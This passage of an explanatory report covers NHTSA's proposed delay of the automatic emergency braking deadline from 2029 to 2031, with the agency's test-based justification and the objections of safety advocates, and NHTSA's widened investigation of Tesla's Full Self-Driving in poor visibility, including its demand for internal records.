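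The deadline for most makers is 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, and moving the deadline for small makers from 2030 to 2032. The change is still a proposed rule, open to public comment for 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

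NHTSA justifies the delay by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. The agency adds in its notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, that makers might be unable to certify some vehicles by 2029 and so be unable to sell them. Perez reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. A bill in the House of Representatives, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*, would write the 2029 deadline into law.

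NHTSA had already postponed a related change, the addition of pedestrian braking to its car-rating programme, from model year 2026 to 2027 (NHTSA, 2025).

Defect investigators can demand a carmaker's internal records as well as study how its cars behave. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, after nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. This is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pursues a recall. 快科技 reports that the agency ordered Tesla to hand over internal messages, test records and underlying data by 12 August.
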